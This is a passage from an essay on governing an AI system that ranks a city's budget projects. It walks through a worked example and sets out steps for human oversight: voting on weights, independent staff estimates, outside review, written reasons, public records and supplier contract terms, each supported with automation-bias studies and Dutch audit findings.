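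Voting on the weights before the ranking appears keeps councillors from choosing them to suit a favourite project. This argument is strong, but no experiment supports it. The drawback is mainly political. Everyone can support "a safer and better connected city", but when councillors vote for a weighting of four to one, some residents learn that their project counts for less.

Councillors may also discover what they want only when they see what it costs, as Wildavsky argued about objectives in general. They should be free to change the weight later, as long as they hold a second public vote and keep the first results. The software should log every run, so that the council can check whether someone else has been choosing the weight, for example by trying 30 different weights and showing the council only one of the results.

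### Writing an estimate first

Next, the city's engineers and planners estimate what each project would achieve and file their figures before anyone opens the system's estimates. They agree in advance to investigate any gap of more than 20 per cent between the two.

| Project | Cost, millions | Staff estimate | System's estimate | Agreed figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storm drains | 30 | 1,100 homes | 1,400 homes | 1,200 homes |
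| River wall | 25 | 800 homes | 800 homes | 800 homes |
| East clinic | 20 | 5,200 residents | 5,000 residents | 5,000 residents |
| West clinic | 10 | 1,900 residents | 2,000 residents | 2,000 residents |
| Footbridge | 15 | 2,500 residents | 3,500 residents | 3,500 residents |

Two gaps are large enough to investigate. Both estimates for the storm drains were wrong, because the system's flood map included 200 homes that an older scheme already protects and the engineers had missed a street of 100 homes. For the footbridge, the planners had left out a housing estate due to open next year with 1,000 residents, so they accept the system's figure.

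More researchers have tested this step than any other, though never on budgets. Buçinca and colleagues (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people online to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal and replace it. A simulated AI suggested an answer and was wrong a quarter of the time. In some rounds people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. In others they had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

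When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64 per cent of the time if they saw the suggestion at once, and 48 per cent of the time in the slower designs. Correct answers rose from 8 per cent to 27 per cent in the slower designs. People who had no AI got 49 per cent of the same questions right, so the slower designs undid only part of the harm.

Across all the questions, the slower designs made no significant difference. Judging from the averages, when the AI was right, the slower designs reduced the share of correct answers from about 72 per cent to 67. If the AI had been wrong only a tenth of the time and people had behaved the same way, slowing them down would have lowered their overall score by two or three points. The three slower designs worked about equally well, so the experiment doesn't show that writing an answer first is better than waiting.

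Professionals show a similar pattern. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) gave 19 veterinary radiologists 40 X-rays of dogs and an AI tool that outperformed them. Those who recorded a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer agreed with it less, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely changed their minds afterward. They took no longer than the others. But they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with the AI, whereas a finance office needs officials to be more willing to seek one in that situation.

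A newer trial slightly favours seeing the AI's answer first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a customised GPT-4 with 70 doctors in 2026. Doctors scored 75 per cent on written cases with ordinary reference materials, 82 per cent when they gave their own analysis before seeing the AI's, and 85 per cent when the AI went first. The difference between the last two scores could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, doctors who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher than those who gave their own analysis first, a statistically significant difference.

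Other experiments have found no benefit. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation in AI conversations, cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three designs of this kind failed to reduce the bias from AI recommendations in that study. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give language models, notes that such designs may even make automation bias worse.

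On this evidence, a city shouldn't expect first estimates to make its staff more accurate on average. The better reason to use them is that they give the city two independent figures for the same project, so staff can look for mistakes where the figures differ widely. In this city, the gaps exposed three mistakes, one by the system and two by the staff. This reason rests on argument, and it holds only if the staff and the system tend to make different mistakes. For example, engineers who used the same old flood map as the system would also have missed the 200 homes.

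The system must not be given the staff's figures either. Everett and colleagues compared a sample of the AI's analyses with the doctors' initial ones. When the doctor had gone first, the AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 per cent of cases, compared with 3 per cent when the AI had gone first. The AI was supposed to analyse each case independently, but its analysis seems to have drifted towards what the doctor had written. If a planner pastes an estimate into the prompt, agreement between that estimate and the system's is weak evidence that either is right.

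First estimates take more staff time than any other step before the vote, and many people will want to skip them. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes an analysis of more than 100 studies that found people generally prefer to avoid mental effort. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people handled wrong advice best with the designs they liked and trusted least, and the benefit went mostly to those who enjoy thinking hard. A city with 200 small projects could require first estimates only for projects above 5 million and a random sample of the rest. If staff estimates start to match the system's almost exactly, staff are probably looking at its answers first.

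### Asking what would reverse the order

The system now searches the combinations that cost no more than 60 million. It returns the two highest-scoring ones and, at the council's request, the best plan without flood works.

| Plan | Projects | Cost, millions | Homes protected | Residents served | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full drains | Storm drains, both clinics | 60 | 1,200 | 7,000 | 11,800 |
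| River wall | River wall, east clinic, footbridge | 60 | 800 | 8,500 | 11,700 |
| No flood works | Both clinics, footbridge | 45 | 0 | 10,500 | 10,500 |

Full drains comes first by less than 1 per cent. Its lead would have been 900 points with the system's original figure of 1,400 homes, so correcting the flood map made the result much closer. The system should state next to the scores that the river wall plan wins if a home counts for less than 3.75 residents, or if the storm drains would protect fewer than 1,175 homes. Councillors can then see that the result depends on their vote to count one home as four residents, and on an estimate that could easily be out by 25 homes.

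The east clinic appears in all three plans, so the table can't show what the city gives up by building it. Staff ask for the best plan without it, which scores 10,300. The clinic therefore belongs in the budget unless it would serve fewer than 3,500 people, and both estimates are well above that.

The case for this step rests mostly on argument, but related experiments suggest how to present the results. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 people found that explanations made people less likely to accept wrong advice only when checking the explanation took less effort than doing the task. The statement "The order changes below 1,175 homes" meets that condition because an engineer can count homes on a map, whereas twelve pages on how the software works would not. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study in which people could check and steer a data analysis better when the AI split it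 into steps and assumptions they could edit.

This step takes people little effort because the computer does most of it. It is failing if the options barely differ, or if one is so poor that it only makes another look good.

### Letting an outsider attack the plan

The city pays an engineer from a neighbouring council to spend eight days looking for reasons to reject the leading plans. She asks why the storm drains are all or nothing. The public works department had entered them as one project, so the software could only take them or leave them. But 700 of the 1,200 homes stand in the lowest streets, and drains for those streets alone would cost 15 million. Adding them to the plan without flood works uses the whole 60 million:

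score = 700 × 4 + 10,500 = 13,300

This plan scores 1,500 points more than full drains. It leaves 500 homes exposed, at least until a later budget pays for the second stage, but 3,500 more residents gain a service. Full drains would rank higher again only if protecting one home counted for more than providing a service to seven residents. The software could not have found this plan because nobody had entered the option of splitting the project.

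Public auditors provide the best evidence that outsiders find problems a system's owners have missed. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) covered systems for tasks such as awarding housing benefit and checking passport photographs. The court had drawn up its own requirements because the government had none. Three algorithms met them all, including one that matches traffic fines to number plates and one that decides whether people are medically fit to drive. The police had not checked for bias in a system that predicts where and when incidents will happen. Six of the nine organisations didn't know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

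These audits looked mainly at how organisations controlled their systems. An auditor might approve the city's software on that basis without noticing that it treated the storm drains as a single project, so the city also needs someone who knows about drains.

The Dutch interior ministry told parliament that the court was examining three algorithms in its yearly audit, as in previous years (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025). In its *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2026), the court asked for improvements to an algorithm that customs officers use in export checks. It rated the government's export-control policy as mediocre, partly because nobody could establish how far the checks prevented unwanted use of goods abroad.

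A challenge achieves little if the people responsible can ignore it. The court said it was particularly worried by how the police and the migration service responded to its 2022 findings. The OECD found internal review committees for AI in 12 of 36 countries and noted that their effect depends on whether they can make or enforce decisions. In this city, the mayor is not allowed to decide until staff have answered each of the engineer's objections in writing.

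Governments will also feel pressure to drop this step. Pattanayak and colleagues hope that AI agents could speed up budget preparation by "eliminating redundant layers of review". Some layers are surely redundant, such as a third person checking the same addition. A city can identify them by recording what each reviewer changed. But if outside reviewers change nothing for several years, the city should check whether they had enough time and who chose them before concluding that the plans were sound.

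### Deciding, with reasons either way

The mayor recommends drains in stages and signs a one-page note. In it, the mayor accepts leaving 500 homes at risk because 3,500 more people will gain a service, and says the second stage should go into the budget in three years. To recommend full drains instead, the mayor would have had to explain in the note why a home should count for more than seven residents when the council had voted for four, or give a new fact, such as insurers refusing to cover the exposed homes.

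A British ministerial direction records a minister's decision to depart from advice. Here the mayor also has to give reasons for accepting advice, because a busy official has an incentive to accept it if only a departure needs a written explanation. Fourie and colleagues ask for a named person to answer for each decision that a language model contributes to, so signing as "the budget team" would not be enough.

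One experiment suggests that requiring written reasons helps people reject bad recommendations. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) studied 129 university students who had each written a short proposal for a data analysis. A language model gave every student eight suggestions for improving it, four of which were deliberately bad. One relied on a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, and another recommended irrelevant data. Students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion accepted 65 per cent of the bad ones, compared with 41 per cent among students who also had to justify each choice. Those who gave reasons also accepted slightly more of the good suggestions, 86 per cent against 81.

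This is more encouraging than the results on writing an estimate first, because students became more sceptical of bad advice without rejecting more good advice. But they still accepted two in five of the bad suggestions, and many of their reasons were superficial. A mayor has more at stake than a student in a class exercise, and also has staff who can write the reasons.

Writing the note takes less than a day, and faking it with a language model takes even less. A simple check is to replace the name of the chosen plan with the name of another. If the note still makes sense, it doesn't contain a reason for the choice. For example, a note saying that the plan "balances safety and access" would fail this check.

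### What the council and the public receive

The council must approve the spending, so it receives all four plans with their scores, the weight, and the values at which the ranking changes. It also receives a short statement of the system's role: the software estimated benefits and ranked combinations, staff corrected one of its estimates, an outside engineer proposed the plan the mayor chose, and the mayor wrote the reasons. A councillor who thinks a home should count for eight residents can work out that full drains would then win by 16,600 points to 16,100, and propose an amendment.

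Fourie and colleagues suggest that such a statement should give more detail as a model's role moves from improving the wording to contributing substance. Their own paper is a good example. It states that a language model helped to collect and combine sources, criticised parts of the text, drafted the summary table and helped with the final edit, while the argument is the authors' own. Readers who doubt the table can therefore see that a model drafted it.

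Some governments also publish registers of the algorithms they use. The OECD's 2026 outlook found open registers in only 6 of 36 countries. The Dutch register lists more than 1,300 algorithms, with a purpose and a contact for each. The British register has 131 records, each describing a tool, who is responsible for it, its risks and what the organisation does about them. The totals aren't comparable, because the two countries may count different kinds of system.

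A register shows that a system exists. A resident who found this city's software in the register would not learn that councillors had counted one home as four residents, or that the mayor had turned down full drains. The city should therefore also publish the decision record and link it to the register entry.

Registers allow journalists, councillors and researchers to check algorithms too. They have to do some of this work because the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), at three algorithms a year, would need more than 400 years to examine everything on the Dutch register. In 2024 the court found at least 120 AI systems in Dutch government organisations, with little or no attention paid to the risks of almost half of them, according to NL Times' *Government organizations use at least 120 AI systems* (2024). The court argued in its report that parliament can guide the use of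 AI only if it knows where the government uses it. It also warned that the EU AI Act gives organisations an incentive not to classify their systems as high-risk, since they then avoid its strictest requirements.

There is little evidence on whether publishing any of this improves decisions. Publication also takes work, and Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, says smaller organisations more often lag behind because they have less capacity. A small town could start by publishing only the decision record for its largest budget. If councillors never refer to the weights in a debate, they may not understand them, and the town should rewrite the page before it publishes more.

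### Comparing results and practising without the system

Three years later, the first stage of the drains has cost 16.5 million instead of 15 million. If the second stage overruns by the same proportion, it will also cost 16.5 million, so the council should budget for that. The footbridge serves 2,600 residents, not 3,500, because the developer finished only a small part of the new estate. If the city had not kept both estimates, it would not know that the planners' first one, 2,500, was closer than the figure they accepted from the system.

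The mayor's choice still looks right. With 2,600 residents using the footbridge, the staged-drains plan scores 12,400 and the full-drains plan scores 11,800. A forecast can be badly wrong without changing which plan was best, so staff should check both the forecast and the choice.

The city can't learn much from one footbridge about whether the system or the planners forecast better, but after 20 projects it can compare their average errors. The system will probably look too optimistic even if its errors across all proposals average out to zero, because the city builds the projects with the highest estimates, and some of those are high by mistake. A fairer test would include rejected projects. For example, the city could check whether as many people moved in near the site of a rejected clinic as each forecast had assumed.

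Governments rarely check their AI systems' results this way, although the OECD reports that half of its countries say they use evidence of potential savings or efficiency to decide whether to adopt AI.

Staff also need to practise doing the work themselves, which is part of what Fourie and colleagues mean by control. The Netherlands Court of Audit reported that when the Dutch Social Insurance Bank switched off an algorithm that assessed applications for personal care budgets, civil servants had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. A city that prepares part of its budget by hand each year will know how many extra staff it would need if it switched off its own system. Practice takes up most of the 16 days in this step, and a council looking for savings will probably cut it first. The city could then find that the only person who can explain last year's estimates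 works for the supplier.

### Terms to settle with the supplier

The city has to settle the contract terms before it buys the software, because the contract could prevent it from following these steps. The Netherlands Court of Audit warned in *Understanding algorithms* (2021) that governments could become dependent on outside suppliers. The same year, the court described a minister who had no information about the quality of one algorithm and referred the auditors to the supplier. The court's audit of nine algorithms found two organisations that had outsourced development and management without agreeing who was responsible for what. One could not verify for itself that its algorithm assessed passport photographs correctly, which could lead to discrimination.

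During the review, when access matters most, staff and auditors need to run their own test cases, see the objective function and the data sources, and keep the log. A supplier may object that this would expose trade secrets. Having auditors sign a confidentiality agreement can address much of this concern, but the weights and the ranking rule have to be public because the council votes on them.

The city also needs notice before the supplier changes the model. Fourie and colleagues point out that providers can change their terms without telling anyone. An updated model can likewise change a budget without anyone noticing. Suppose a new version estimates that the river wall would protect 900 homes instead of 800. The river wall plan would then score 12,100 and overtake full drains, although nothing in the city had changed. With 60 days' notice and the old version still running, staff could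 run last year's projects through both versions and ask the supplier to explain any differences. The city should also require the same version throughout a budget round.

The right to end the contract is of little use if the city can't take its records with it. The contract should require the vendor to provide a full copy of the inputs, estimates, settings and logs in a format that other software can read, and a few months of help at a price fixed in advance. The city can test this in the first year by asking for the copy and having staff rebuild one of the plans from it.

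Large suppliers may refuse such terms to a single town. Towns can buy together or use standard contract clauses from the national government, but the OECD found central support for buying AI in only 21 of 36 countries. A town could also use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The OECD notes that governments may prefer these models because they give more control over data and reduce dependence on one supplier. No supplier could then change the model while a budget was being prepared, but the town would have to employ people who can run it.
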